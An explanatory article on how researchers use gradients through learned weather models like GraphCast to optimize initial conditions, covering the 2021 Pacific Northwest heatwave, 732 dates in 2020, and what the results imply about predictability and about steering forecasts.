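# Optimizing the starting conditions of learned weather models, and what it shows about steering forecasts

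## What does a learned weather model start from, and why do small changes to it matter?

A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. It learns to do this from decades of weather records, whereas an older, physics-based model solves equations for the motion and heating of the air. Both start from an initial condition, which is a global grid of values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights.

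Learned models are differentiable, so a computer can calculate how each number in a forecast depends on each number in the initial condition. Since 2024, researchers have used this property to alter initial conditions deliberately. Some looked for starting states that would have given a better forecast of past weather, such as the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Others turned forecasts of ordinary hurricanes into forecasts of extreme ones, or made a model forecast storms that never came. This kind of steering changes only the forecast, not the weather. Researchers don't yet know how much such changes correct errors in the recorded state of the atmosphere and how much they exploit peculiarities of the model. The answer would help show how easily someone could steer a public forecast. Both questions depend on where the initial condition comes from.

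### From observations to an analysis

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and satellites measure the atmosphere at scattered locations. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). Forecasters turn these readings into a complete, regular grid through data assimilation. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), this procedure combines the observations with a short forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result is the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time, and the next forecast starts from it. A later assimilation uses a short forecast from that analysis, so old observations continue to influence new analyses.

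The short forecast, which meteorologists call the background, fills the gaps where no instrument reported. Where an instrument did report, the procedure combines the two values, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. For example, suppose the background gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 K, a thermometer reads 11 °C with a typical error of 0.5 K, and the two errors are independent. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the background and the analysis is 10.8 °C. Its typical error is about 0.45 K, smaller than that of either the background or the thermometer. Real assimilation does this for millions of linked values at once. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), also fits observations spread over several hours, using a model to connect one hour to the next.

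An analysis therefore always differs somewhat from the true state of the atmosphere. This difference is called the analysis error, and meteorologists can only estimate its size because nobody knows the true state. Vonich and Hakim (2026) give one indication of the size in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They optimized 732 initial conditions and found that the average changes were on the order of typical analysis error. The changes had a mean standard deviation of 0.33 K for temperature about 1.5 km up and 0.39 m/s for the east–west wind about 12 km up. At the grid points where the changes varied most, the standard deviations were 0.68 K and 0.88 m/s, still too small for most people to notice outdoors.

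For research, ECMWF has also run data assimilation over past decades with one consistent system. The resulting reanalysis, ERA5, has become the standard record for this field. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most learned models depend on ERA5 and on ECMWF's operational analyses for both training and forecasting. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, and the first data will likely be available at the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, ECMWF, 2026).

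Researchers often start a forecast from ERA5 and then score it against ERA5. The control forecast, which starts from the unaltered initial condition, therefore has zero error at the start, even though ERA5 itself differs from the real atmosphere. A forecast from an altered initial condition starts with some error and can only match or beat the control later.

### From the analysis to a forecast

Much of the work on optimized initial conditions uses Google DeepMind's GraphCast, usually in its smaller version, which has a grid spacing of one degree, or about 110 km at the equator. The model takes in two atmospheric states six hours apart, which together show where the weather is and which way it is moving. Each state contains about 5.4 million numbers, covering six variables at 13 pressure levels and five more fields at the surface. From these two states, the network computes the state six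 hours after the later one. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds this output back in, together with the state before it, and repeats the process. Forty passes produce a forecast with a lead time of ten days, meaning that it looks ten days ahead of its start. The one-degree version has 36.7 million parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Its developers set them by training the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. The grid is too coarse for thunderstorms, so findings from this version apply to weather systems the size of large storms or larger.

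Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, differs in ways that matter when researchers transfer an initial condition between the two models. It takes one input time instead of two, has a finer grid of a quarter of a degree, and leaves out vertical wind and precipitation. It also has separate sets of weights for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Vonich and Hakim used only the 24-hour weights, so a ten-day forecast takes ten passes. With longer steps, errors accumulate fewer times, and ECMWF chose 24-hour steps for that reason in its experimental six-week model, *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

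Three other models appear in the experiments. NVIDIA's SFNO (spherical Fourier neural operator) represents weather fields as combinations of waves on a sphere. Google's NeuralGCM combines a conventional physics solver, which computes how the air moves, with a neural network that supplies the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model. It begins each forecast step with random noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by the two preceding states of the atmosphere, until a plausible next state remains.

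GenCast can produce different forecasts from the same initial condition by using different noise, and a set of these forecasts is called an ensemble. Physics-based systems usually build an ensemble by starting each forecast from a slightly different initial condition. With both methods, a wider spread among the forecasts indicates less certainty.

### Learned models in daily use

Several weather services now run learned models operationally. ECMWF introduced its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in February 2025. On 12 May 2026 it moved to a second version, which produces both a single forecast and an ensemble (ECMWF, 2026), and stopped running outside developers' models in real time.

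The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) fine-tuned GraphCast, training it a little further on data from NOAA's own assimilation system, and put the result into service as the AIGFS in December 2025, according to its *Change Log*. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) describes an upgrade on 27 July 2026, which included fine-tuning on four years of NOAA analyses and changes meant to improve forecasts of hurricane intensity. NOAA also runs a learned ensemble of 31 members and pools it with 31 physics-based ones. The combination consistently beats either half alone, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*.

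Germany's weather service, the DWD, started its model AICON on 2 March 2026. DWD's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026) presents it as a complement to the physics-based model ICON, which stays in service. China's national weather service has rolled out a model named Fengqing nationwide for use alongside conventional forecasting, China Daily reported.

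These services have mostly changed the forecast step. In most cases, a physics-based system still produces the analysis. The AIFS starts from the analysis of ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), NOAA's learned ensemble starts from the states of its physics-based counterpart, and the DWD trained AICON on 15 years of analyses made with ICON. A learned model used this way starts with any errors in the analysis, and its training has fitted it to analyses of a particular kind.

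ECMWF encountered this dependence while preparing its May upgrade, which changed the IFS analysis substantially. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that starting the first version of the AIFS from the new analysis raised errors in temperature two metres above the ground by up to 20%. The upgrade was meant to improve forecasts, but the new analysis differed statistically from those the network was trained on. Fine-tuning on a few months of the new analyses restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, apart from a small effect in the Arctic. ECMWF (2026) now advises users that any IFS upgrade will very probably require an AIFS upgrade too, because of the initial conditions.

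One exception is ECMWF's AI-DOP, a prototype that has been running in real time and forecasts directly from observations, without using an analysis. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows to build its own starting state, then forecasts from there. So far it uses only a limited part of the available observations.

### Why small differences grow

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states develop into different weather. Vonich and Hakim measured this divergence in GraphCast with a twin experiment. They ran a forecast from ERA5, then ran it again after adding random noise to one field, the geopotential, which gives the height of the pressure surfaces. The noise was about a quarter the size of the error in ECMWF's operational analyses. They did this for twenty dates spread over 2020 and tracked the difference between each pair of forecasts for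 30 days.

The gap between the two forecasts shrank at first. Most random noise resembles no weather pattern, and the model presumably smoothed it away. From about day three, the remaining difference doubled roughly once a day, until the forecasts were as different as two unrelated weather maps. At that rate, a difference grows about 128-fold between day three and day ten.

The same error growth limits how far better observations can extend a forecast. If errors double every day, halving the initial error gains one day of useful forecast, and cutting it to a tenth gains a little over three. This is one reason forecasters have long put the limit for predicting particular weather at about two weeks. ECMWF also says that most of the information in the initial state is lost by then. Researchers separately dispute whether learned models reproduce the butterfly effect in the strict sense, which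 is the very fast growth of the smallest disturbances.

The early shrinking in the twin experiment suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A change spread at random over the globe can shrink for days, while a change of the same size in the right pattern can start growing immediately. Anyone who wants to improve or spoil a forecast needs to find that pattern.

### Gradients and backpropagation

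It can be found with the gradient of a loss, a single number that measures how far a forecast is from some target, usually as a weighted average of squared errors. The gradient has one entry for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when that value changes slightly. If the entry for the temperature at one point over the Pacific is −0.02 per kelvin, then warming that point by 0.1 K lowers the loss by about 0.002.

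One could compile this list by changing one value slightly, rerunning the forecast, recording the loss, and restoring the value before moving on to the next. GraphCast's two input states together contain nearly eleven million values, so this would take nearly eleven million forecasts. Backpropagation produces the whole list from a single forecast and one pass backward through the same calculations. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives, so the program can start at the loss and work back through the six-hour steps from last to first, multiplying derivatives until it reaches the initial condition.

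Meteorologists calculated how forecasts respond to small changes in their starting conditions long before they used neural networks. For a physics-based model, they write an adjoint model, a companion program that computes gradients using a linear approximation of the physics around one particular forecast. Variational data assimilation uses these gradients to fit the analysis to observations. A University of Reading data assimilation blog post (Higgs, 2026) describes the gradient analysis of a neural network as the same sort of sensitivity calculation applied to a different kind of model. But building an adjoint for a large physics-based model takes experts a lot of work, whereas neural network software computes gradients automatically.

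A learned weather model provides gradients because training depends on them. Developers feed the network a past state from ERA5, compare its forecast with ERA5 data for the following hours, and use the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, leaving the inputs fixed. They repeat this over many years of weather, and the resulting weights have to work for every date. Initial-condition optimization instead keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. Because a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, this also takes many small steps, each with a new forecast and gradient. The result is an altered initial condition for one date, which the same model can run forward like any other.

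## How is a better initial condition computed?

In this field, a better initial condition is one that brings a model's forecast closer to a chosen target, usually the weather ERA5 records for the following days. It need not be closer to the true state of the atmosphere. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) computed such an initial condition for GraphCast, using the June 2021 heatwave as a test case. They have since refined the method, and other researchers have adapted it to other models.

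### The algorithm

The computation begins with the two ERA5 states, six hours apart, that GraphCast needs as input. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Run GraphCast from the current pair of states over a chosen range of lead times, the optimization window.
2. Compare the forecast with ERA5 at every six-hour step and combine the errors into the loss.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in both input states.
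4. Change each value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 1 with the altered states.

In its simplest form, step 4 follows the rule

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is all the input values after i rounds, and x₀ is the unaltered ERA5 data. L is the loss and ∂L/∂xᵢ is its gradient. The learning rate η (eta) sets the step length. The minus sign is there because the gradient points toward higher loss.

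The program leaves the land–sea mask, the terrain height and the incoming sunlight as they are. Because it adjusts both input states, it can change a storm's motion as well as its position. If the adjustments push humidity or rainfall slightly below zero, the program resets those values to zero, which has a negligible effect on the forecast.

Each starting date needs its own optimization, which ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the loss stops falling. In their study of 732 dates, Vonich and Hakim found that running ten times as many rounds brought no appreciable improvement. The loss levels off above zero, at least partly because no starting state can fully make up for GraphCast's errors over a long forecast.

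### The loss

Vonich and Hakim use the loss that GraphCast's developers used to train the network, a weighted average of squared errors:

L = (1/T) Σₜ (1/N) Σₚ Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ aₚ (x̂ₜₚⱼ − xₜₚⱼ)²

- x̂ₜₚⱼ is the forecast value of quantity j at grid point p and time step t, and xₜₚⱼ is the ERA5 value. There are 83 quantities at each point.
- T is the number of six-hour steps in the window, which is 40 for ten days. N is the number of grid points, about 65,000.
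- aₚ is the area of the grid cell. It keeps the closely spaced points near the poles from counting too much.
- wⱼ is a weight for the pressure level, largest near the ground.
- sⱼ is a scaling factor based on how much each quantity changes over time in the training data. It makes errors in temperature, wind and humidity comparable.

The formula gives every lead time the same weight, but forecast errors grow over time, so the last days of the window contribute most of the loss. The optimization can therefore reduce the total loss by making the forecast slightly worse at the start and much better later. In the heatwave case, the altered initial condition increased the error for less than a day and reduced it after that.

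The loss can be summed over the grid points in one region instead of the whole globe. For the heatwave, Vonich and Hakim computed one initial condition with the global loss and another with a regional loss that included only the points between 42° and 60° N and between 130° and 110° W. With the regional loss, the program can still change the initial condition anywhere on Earth.

### A worked example

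A toy atmosphere with two patterns shows why small changes can be enough. The growing pattern starts with amount a and doubles every day, and the fading pattern starts with amount b and halves every day. After five days, the amounts are 32a and b/32.

Moving the five-day forecast by 16 units takes a = 0.5 with the growing pattern, since 32 × 0.5 = 16, and b = 512 with the fading pattern. If the analysis error is typically about one unit, a change of 0.5 is within the uncertainty of the analysis, but a change of 512 would make the initial condition look nothing like the observed weather.

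For the growing pattern, the loss is (32a − 16)² and its gradient is 64(32a − 16). At a = 0 the gradient is −1,024. With a learning rate of 1/2,048, the update rule gives

a = 0 − (1/2,048) × (−1,024) = 0.5

and the loss falls to zero in one step. For the fading pattern, the loss is (b/32 − 16)², with a gradient of only −1 at b = 0. The same learning rate moves b by about 0.0005, and at that pace it would take more than 700,000 steps to get halfway to 512.

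A small change to the initial condition can therefore produce only some outcomes. An outcome that no growing pattern leads to would require a large and conspicuous change, or might be unreachable. The size of the change needed also depends on lead time. Over ten days the growing pattern increases 1,024-fold, so moving the forecast by 16 units takes an initial change of only about 0.016.

Longer lead times also require a smaller learning rate. In the five-day example, any learning rate above 1/1,024 makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so the loss rises. For ten days, the limit is about a thousand times lower.

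One step is enough for the toy forecast because it responds in exact proportion to the change. A real forecast doesn't respond proportionally, because a growing disturbance alters the winds that carry it and eventually stops growing. The program therefore has to recompute the gradient many times.

### Refinements for longer forecasts

The published experiments replace the simple update rule with Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of each value's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and uses them to set a separate step for each value. This keeps the steps from becoming huge where the gradient is steep or tiny where it is shallow. In the toy example, Adam's first step would move a and b by the same amount, even though one gradient is 1,024 times the other. Vonich and Hakim used a learning rate of 0.001 and lowered it for windows longer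 than 14 days.

When the window is longer than about five days, the loss has so many valleys and flat spots that the steps can easily get stuck. The 2024 method fitted the whole window at once, in at most 100 rounds. For the 732 dates, Vonich and Hakim began with a two-day window and widened it three days at a time, starting each new window from the previous result. Once the forecast follows ERA5 closely for five days, it needs less correction to match days six to eight. They ran 100 rounds for each window shorter than ten days, 50 for each window between ten and 20 days, and 25 for each longer one. Reaching the maximum window of 32 days therefore took 575 rounds. Kyle Swanson and colleagues had widened the window in a similar way for data assimilation in 1998.

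Rounding errors set another limit, because they grow like any other small difference. The 2024 experiments used a number format with only two or three significant digits. Runs from the same initial condition drifted apart because rounding varied from run to run. The benefit of the optimization disappeared after about 22.5 days, and Vonich and Hakim suspected that the format was partly responsible. They later used single precision, with about seven digits, for windows of up to 14 days, and double precision, with about sixteen, for windows of up to 32 days. The extra digits help because an error of one part in ten million, if it doubled daily, would become as large as the value itself after about 23 days.

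One optimization does not need a weather service's supercomputer. In double precision, it takes about four hours on a single NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, or about 25 seconds per round if that time covers all 575 rounds. Memory is the tighter constraint, because backpropagation needs intermediate results from every six-hour step. The processor's 80 GB ran out at 32 days, or 128 steps. Storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest during the backward pass reduces the memory needed. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) used this technique to optimize forecasts with a coarse version of NeuralGCM on a 16 GB card.

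### Keeping the change small and smooth

The basic loss measures only the forecast, so it places no direct limit on how much the program changes the initial condition. Changes that fade quickly also barely affect the loss. In the toy example, adding one unit of the fading pattern changes the five-day forecast by only 0.03. Learned models remove fine-grained noise so well that it can build up in an optimized initial condition with little effect on the loss. Adam probably makes this worse because it enlarges the steps for values with small gradients.

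Researchers deal with this by adding penalties to the loss. In simplified form, the program then minimizes

J = L + λ Σ(δx)² + μ Σ(∇²δx)²

where δx is the difference between the altered initial condition and ERA5. The term with λ (lambda) penalizes large changes. The term with μ (mu) penalizes rough ones, because ∇²δx compares the change at each grid point with the changes at its four neighbours. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, added the roughness penalty to their earlier method and chose its weight by trial.

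Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, penalize noise in another way when they optimize hurricane forecasts with NeuralGCM. A noisy state changes abruptly as soon as the model starts, so they add a term for how much the model's pressure surfaces shift in the first hour. Without this term, noise accumulated during the optimization. They also penalize the size of the change to the initial condition, and they stress that the user chooses how strong this penalty is. With no penalty, the initial condition can move as far from ERA5 as the optimization steps take it, and with an extremely strong one, the result is the control forecast.

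A small change to the initial condition is weak evidence of realism if a size penalty forced it to be small. Vonich and Hakim's optimizations for the heatwave and the 732 dates had no such penalty, but the changes were about as large as typical analysis errors. The toy example suggests the changes stayed small because growing patterns have the steepest gradients, and a small amount of them changes the forecast a lot.

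### Earlier methods

Most earlier work on this problem used adjoint models. In *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, Errico (1997) explains that one adjoint run gives the gradient of one chosen forecast feature with respect to every initial value, and takes about as much computation as a forecast. He tested the adjoint's estimates on a 24-hour forecast of a rapidly deepening Atlantic storm in February 1982. When he changed the humidity in the lower atmosphere by up to one gram per kilogram over an area 2,000 km across, the adjoint's estimate of the effect on the storm's rotation was within 17% of the full model's result.

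The estimate gets worse as the disturbance grows and the linear approximation becomes less accurate. Vonich and Hakim estimate that it is useful for less than about five days. Processes that switch on and off, such as condensation, are also difficult to handle because they have no clear derivative at the switching point, so the programmer has to approximate one.

The closest precursor to the new method dates from the 1990s. Rabier and colleagues (1996), in *Sensitivity of Forecast Errors to Initial Conditions*, used an adjoint to calculate how the initial condition affected the error of a two-day forecast. They measured that error against the analysis for the day being forecast, so, like Vonich and Hakim, they worked with hindsight. They computed one gradient and found a suitable step length largely by trial and error. Klinker, Rabier and Gelaro (1998), in *Estimation of Key Analysis Errors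 Using the Adjoint Technique*, repeated the calculation a few times and named the resulting changes "key analysis errors", meaning the part of the analysis error that causes most of the short-range forecast error.

*The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations and their interpretation* (Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson, 2004) describes a two-day forecast from the winter of 2001–02 that was wrong by up to 12 K east of Japan. Changing the initial temperature over Japan by 1.2 K corrected the error. The effect grew tenfold in two days, whereas a difference that doubles daily grows fourfold. Gradient methods favour the fastest-growing patterns, so a well-chosen change can have a larger effect than average error growth suggests.

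Klinker and colleagues stopped after three iterations in their case study because further ones amplified noise, much of it in patterns that the model damps. They also kept to forecasts of two days or less, for which the linear approximation was still usable. Isaksen and colleagues later showed that very different changes to the initial condition could improve a forecast about equally, which cast doubt on the name "key analysis errors".

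4D-Var, ECMWF's assimilation method, also adjusts an initial condition with gradients. Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn (2019), in *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather*, write the quantity it minimizes as

J = J_b + J_o

J_b measures the distance from the background, and J_o measures the distance from the observations. Both account for the expected errors, so J_b works as a size penalty based on statistics, whereas Hakim and Agrawal chose their penalty by hand.

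4D-Var can take many iterations, but each round of linear calculations eventually requires a new run of the full model and a new linear approximation around it. This takes a lot of computing with a physics-based model, and assimilation windows are typically only about 12 hours long. A learned model needs so little computing that the program can use the full nonlinear model in every round. 4D-Var still has the advantage of using only observations that forecasters already have.

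In the early 2000s, Mu Mu and colleagues proposed the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, which is computed with the full nonlinear model. It is the change to the initial condition, within a fixed size limit, that moves the forecast furthest from the control forecast at a chosen time. It can show how wrong a forecast could become, but it does not by itself bring the forecast closer to the real weather. Computing it with a physics-based model generally required an adjoint. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, a 2026 study of the learned model FuXi, uses automatic gradients instead.

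None of these methods combined many rounds of the full nonlinear model with a target more than about five days ahead. Learned models made this combination practical. Hakim and Agrawal, for example, ran 1,000 rounds for each storm they studied, although their forecasts covered only two to four days.

Automatic gradients are now available for a physics-based model as well as for learned ones. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes a version of WRF, a widely used regional model, that supports backpropagation through 100 time steps with all its physics enabled. Its gradients are approximate where processes switch on and off, but its developers consider them good enough for adjusting initial conditions. Researchers could eventually use such models to test whether long optimizations work equally well with conventional physics.

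A model's exact gradient can also be wrong for the atmosphere. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The equations are known, so the researchers could compare the network's gradients with the correct ones. The gradient errors were sometimes largest where the network forecast best. Lorenz-63 is far simpler than global weather, but the result means GraphCast's accuracy alone does not guarantee realistic gradients.

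### The target

The algorithm needs a target because the loss measures the forecast's distance from it. In the experiments on past weather, the target is the ERA5 record of the days after the forecast began. A forecaster on 20 June 2021 had no such record for 30 June. The optimization shows that a starting state existed that would have produced a much better forecast, but not how to find it in time. Vonich and Hakim describe real-time use as an open question.

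Inside the optimization window, the resulting improvements therefore show how closely GraphCast can be made to follow weather that has already happened. They average 86% at ten days, but they don't indicate what a weather service could achieve. They are still informative because the program cannot copy the answer into the forecast. In a ten-day window, it adjusts two initial states to match 40 later ones, and GraphCast has to produce all 40 in sequence. But neighbouring values in a weather map are strongly related, so matching 40 states is less demanding than it would be if the values were independent.

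Little of the benefit is possible without knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim averaged the changes for all 732 dates and added that average to each ERA5 starting state, the loss fell by only 1–2%, so most of the benefit came from corrections specific to each date. Forecasters could use learned models to fit the latest observations over longer assimilation windows, as Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2024, but those observations would not include the weather being forecast.

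The target can also be weather that did not happen. Hakim and Agrawal aimed for an invented storm off the US East Coast, Whittaker and Di Luca for a hotter heatwave, and Hoffman and colleagues, using 4D-Var, for less hurricane damage. Someone steering a forecast with this method only has to choose an outcome and doesn't need to know what the weather will do, as they would if they were correcting the forecast.

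## How much did the forecasts of the 2021 heatwave and of other dates improve?

GraphCast forecast the 2021 heatwave almost perfectly ten days ahead when started from an optimized initial condition. The method worked about as well for 732 starting times in 2020, cutting the ten-day loss by 86% on average. Both results need interpretation because the loss is a squared error and the method uses hindsight.

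### The heatwave

The heatwave set Canada's temperature record, 49.6 °C at Lytton in British Columbia, and killed more than 1,400 people, according to Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*. By one ranking, only five heatwaves anywhere since 1960 have been more extreme. A strong ridge of high pressure stalled over the region. Moist air had crossed the Pacific the week before, and the heat released as its vapour condensed strengthened the ridge. The heatwave came after GraphCast's training period.

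Ordinary forecasts predicted the heatwave only about a week ahead. Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, tested eight learned models and found that they forecast it accurately only at lead times under seven days, much like ECMWF's physics-based IFS. Oertel, Pickl and colleagues (2023), in *Everything hits at once*, also found that the record temperatures could be predicted no more than seven days ahead, because forecasts first had to predict a chain of rain-bearing weather systems correctly. But one of the 250 members of an IFS ensemble predicted the heatwave well 12 days ahead, which suggested to Vonich and Hakim that a somewhat different initial condition could make a ten-day forecast accurate.

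The researchers started GraphCast from ERA5 at midnight UTC on 20 June 2021 and looked at its forecast for midnight UTC on 30 June, which is late afternoon on 29 June in the Pacific Northwest. ERA5 shows a large ridge there then, with the 500 hPa pressure surface above 5,940 m and temperatures near the ground more than 25 °C above the June average. The control forecast had a trough, a dip in the pressure surface that usually brings cooler weather, close to where the ridge formed. Its temperatures were only slightly above the June average, and part of that difference arose because late June is normally warmer than the month as a whole.

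Optimizing with the global loss replaced the trough with a ridge and put the extreme heat in the right place. It cut the ten-day loss over the Pacific Northwest by about 85%, even though the global loss gives that region no special weight. Optimizing with the regional loss cut it by over 90%, and the forecast matched ERA5 even in the shape of the ridge and the neighbouring trough. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that reduction as roughly 94%.

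In the control, the regional loss doubled about every 1.4 days. With the globally optimized start, it grew about as fast for five days and then shrank, returning to its day-three level on day eight. With the regionally optimized start, it barely grew until day eight. Errors normally don't shrink partway through a forecast, but they can here because the optimization target includes the later weather.

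The optimized forecast of the 500 hPa surface was worse than the control for less than a day, as it has to be at first when ERA5 is the reference. After that it was better nearly everywhere, and the margin grew. Isaksen and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the older adjoint-based corrections, which often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

### The size of the changes

The optimization changed ERA5 by less than 1 K everywhere. The table gives the differences that Vonich and Hakim reported between ERA5 and the globally optimized starting conditions.

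| Quantity | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at pressure levels | 0.05 K | 0.81 K |
| Temperature 2 m above the ground | 0.08 K | 0.98 K |
| East–west wind at pressure levels | 0.04 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| North–south wind at pressure levels | 0.03 m/s | 0.53 m/s |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.06 hPa | 0.71 hPa |
| Specific humidity | 0.0012 g/kg | 0.26 g/kg |
| Geopotential height | 1.3 m | 40.5 m |
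| Rain over six hours | 0.007 mm | 0.09 mm |

The changes in the regionally optimized start were within 20% of these, and most were smaller. Even the largest changes are about the size of ordinary observation and analysis errors, and the typical change is more than ten times smaller. The 40.5 m height change seems to be an exception. Near sea level, a pressure change of 0.71 hPa corresponds to only about 6 m of height, so the largest height change is probably high in the atmosphere, where the effects of slight warming or cooling in all the air below add up.

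Small changes might work through fine detail that no network of instruments could ever map, or they might work by slightly shifting large weather systems. Vonich and Hakim tested this by writing the regionally optimized changes as a sum of waves on the sphere and keeping only features about 3° (roughly 330 km) across or larger. By their count, this filter removed over 99% of the components, but that count appears to refer to a quarter-degree grid. On GraphCast's one-degree grid, the same filter would remove nearly 90%.

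The filtered start produced a forecast very similar to the one from the full set of changes. Keeping only features of 6° or larger weakened the ridge and the heat in the forecast, but it was still much better than the control. This test was run in Pangu-Weather rather than GraphCast, and the forecasts were compared on maps, without percentages.

Most of the benefit therefore came from broad patterns. Vonich and Hakim concluded that today's observing network may be able to detect errors of this kind. The large scale of the patterns makes this plausible, but detection is difficult because their amplitude is small, about the same as that of the errors that remain after data assimilation has used the available observations.

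To find out how far ahead the method could improve forecasts, they also ran 28.5-day forecasts from 1 June to 30 June 2021, using ten optimization windows between 2.5 and 25 days long. For comparison, they made 100 control runs from the same ERA5 state, which diverged only because of rounding. A 2.5-day window only delayed the growth of errors. A ten-day window kept the error low for ten days. The error then grew quickly, but the forecast stayed better than the controls until about day 22. No window helped beyond about 22.5 days. They tested only one starting time, and the low-precision arithmetic may have set the limit.

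### Other dates

The larger study covers midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020. Vonich and Hakim optimized each of the 732 starts over a 14-day window. At ten days, the reduction in the loss ranged from 77% to 91% across all the starts.

The optimization helped in every season and every weather situation in 2020. This consistency is at least as notable as the average improvement, because ordinary forecasts are much better in some weather patterns than in others, and weather services see occasional "busts", when a forecast for a whole region goes badly wrong. Vonich and Hakim later optimized 36 starting conditions from 2017 and reduced the loss by 79%. That figure covers the whole ten-day window, including the early days when the control forecast has little error to remove, so it isn't directly comparable with the 86% at day ten.

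### What the percentages mean

The loss averages squared errors, so its percentage reduction is larger than the reduction in the typical error, measured in degrees or metres per second. If the loss falls by 86%, the typical error falls to √0.14 ≈ 0.37 of its former size, a reduction of about 63%. A typical error of 5 K would shrink to about 1.9 K. By the same conversion, the range of 77% to 91% becomes 52% to 70%, and the heatwave's 85% and 90% become about 61% and 68%.

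The loss also combines 83 quantities, so the typical error in rainfall or surface temperature may not have fallen by 63%. The improvement is measured against a control that has lost most of its skill by day ten, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

For 61 of the starts, one every six days, Vonich and Hakim used double-precision arithmetic to extend the window to 32 days. These forecasts had about as much error on day 15 as the control had on day five. On day 20, according to Hakim and colleagues, they were about as good as the control was on day seven, and their loss was about 68% below the control's day-20 loss. That is a reduction of about 43% in typical error.

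From day 2.5 to day 14, the loss of the optimized forecasts doubled every 5.8 days. This rate describes the error that the optimization couldn't remove, including error from GraphCast itself, so it isn't the rate at which small errors grow in the atmosphere. Each forecast's error grew faster after the end of its optimization window. The forecasts optimized over 14 days lost their advantage near day 30, and those optimized over 32 days lost it around day 37.

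### How far ahead the skill lasts

It is hard to tell from the loss when a forecast stops being useful, because GraphCast becomes unstable in very long forecasts and its error never quite levels off. Vonich and Hakim therefore used the anomaly correlation, a standard score in weather forecasting. It compares a map of the forecast's departures from the normal weather for the time of year with a map of the actual departures. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Forecasters commonly treat 0.6 as the lowest score at which a forecast is useful in practice.

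For the height of the 500 hPa surface, the correlation between the optimized forecasts and the real maps stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. A learned model started from ordinary ERA5 data stays above 0.6 for about nine days, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). The optimized forecasts' correlation remained statistically significant until day 33. The threshold for significance was 0.32, at which the forecast map accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the real one.

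These limits apply to the broad pressure pattern, which the optimized forecasts matched better than temperature or wind. In the worst of the 30-day cases, which began on 13 March 2020, the forecast still had the ridge over Canada and the trough over Korea on day 20. Matching those large features is far less than a usable temperature forecast for a particular city would require.

The limit in these results measures something different from the traditional two-week limit, so the two need not conflict. Most earlier studies measured how long two nearly identical states take to become as different as two random ones. With physics-based models, their estimates ranged from about 15 days to somewhat over 20. Vonich and Hakim instead measured the lead time at which changing the starting state can no longer reduce the error. GraphCast can be chaotic in the earlier studies' sense and still have some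 starting state whose forecast follows the real weather for a month.

Such a state would have to be more precise than any thermometer or satellite measurement, since windows longer than 14 days needed finer adjustments than single precision allows. So the 30-day result gives little evidence of what better observations could achieve, although the filtering test suggests they could bring some of the ten-day improvement.

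Vonich and Hakim argued that because the optimized forecasts followed real weather, the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, although they have since become less sure. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason for caution. They trained networks on a toy system in which slow variables, representing large weather patterns, interact with fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but small errors grew about eight times more slowly in the network than in the toy system itself. Learned weather models also train on data that leave out fast, small-scale motions. If their errors grow too slowly for the same reason, a GraphCast forecast from optimized starting conditions could stay close to the real weather for longer than the real atmosphere would allow.

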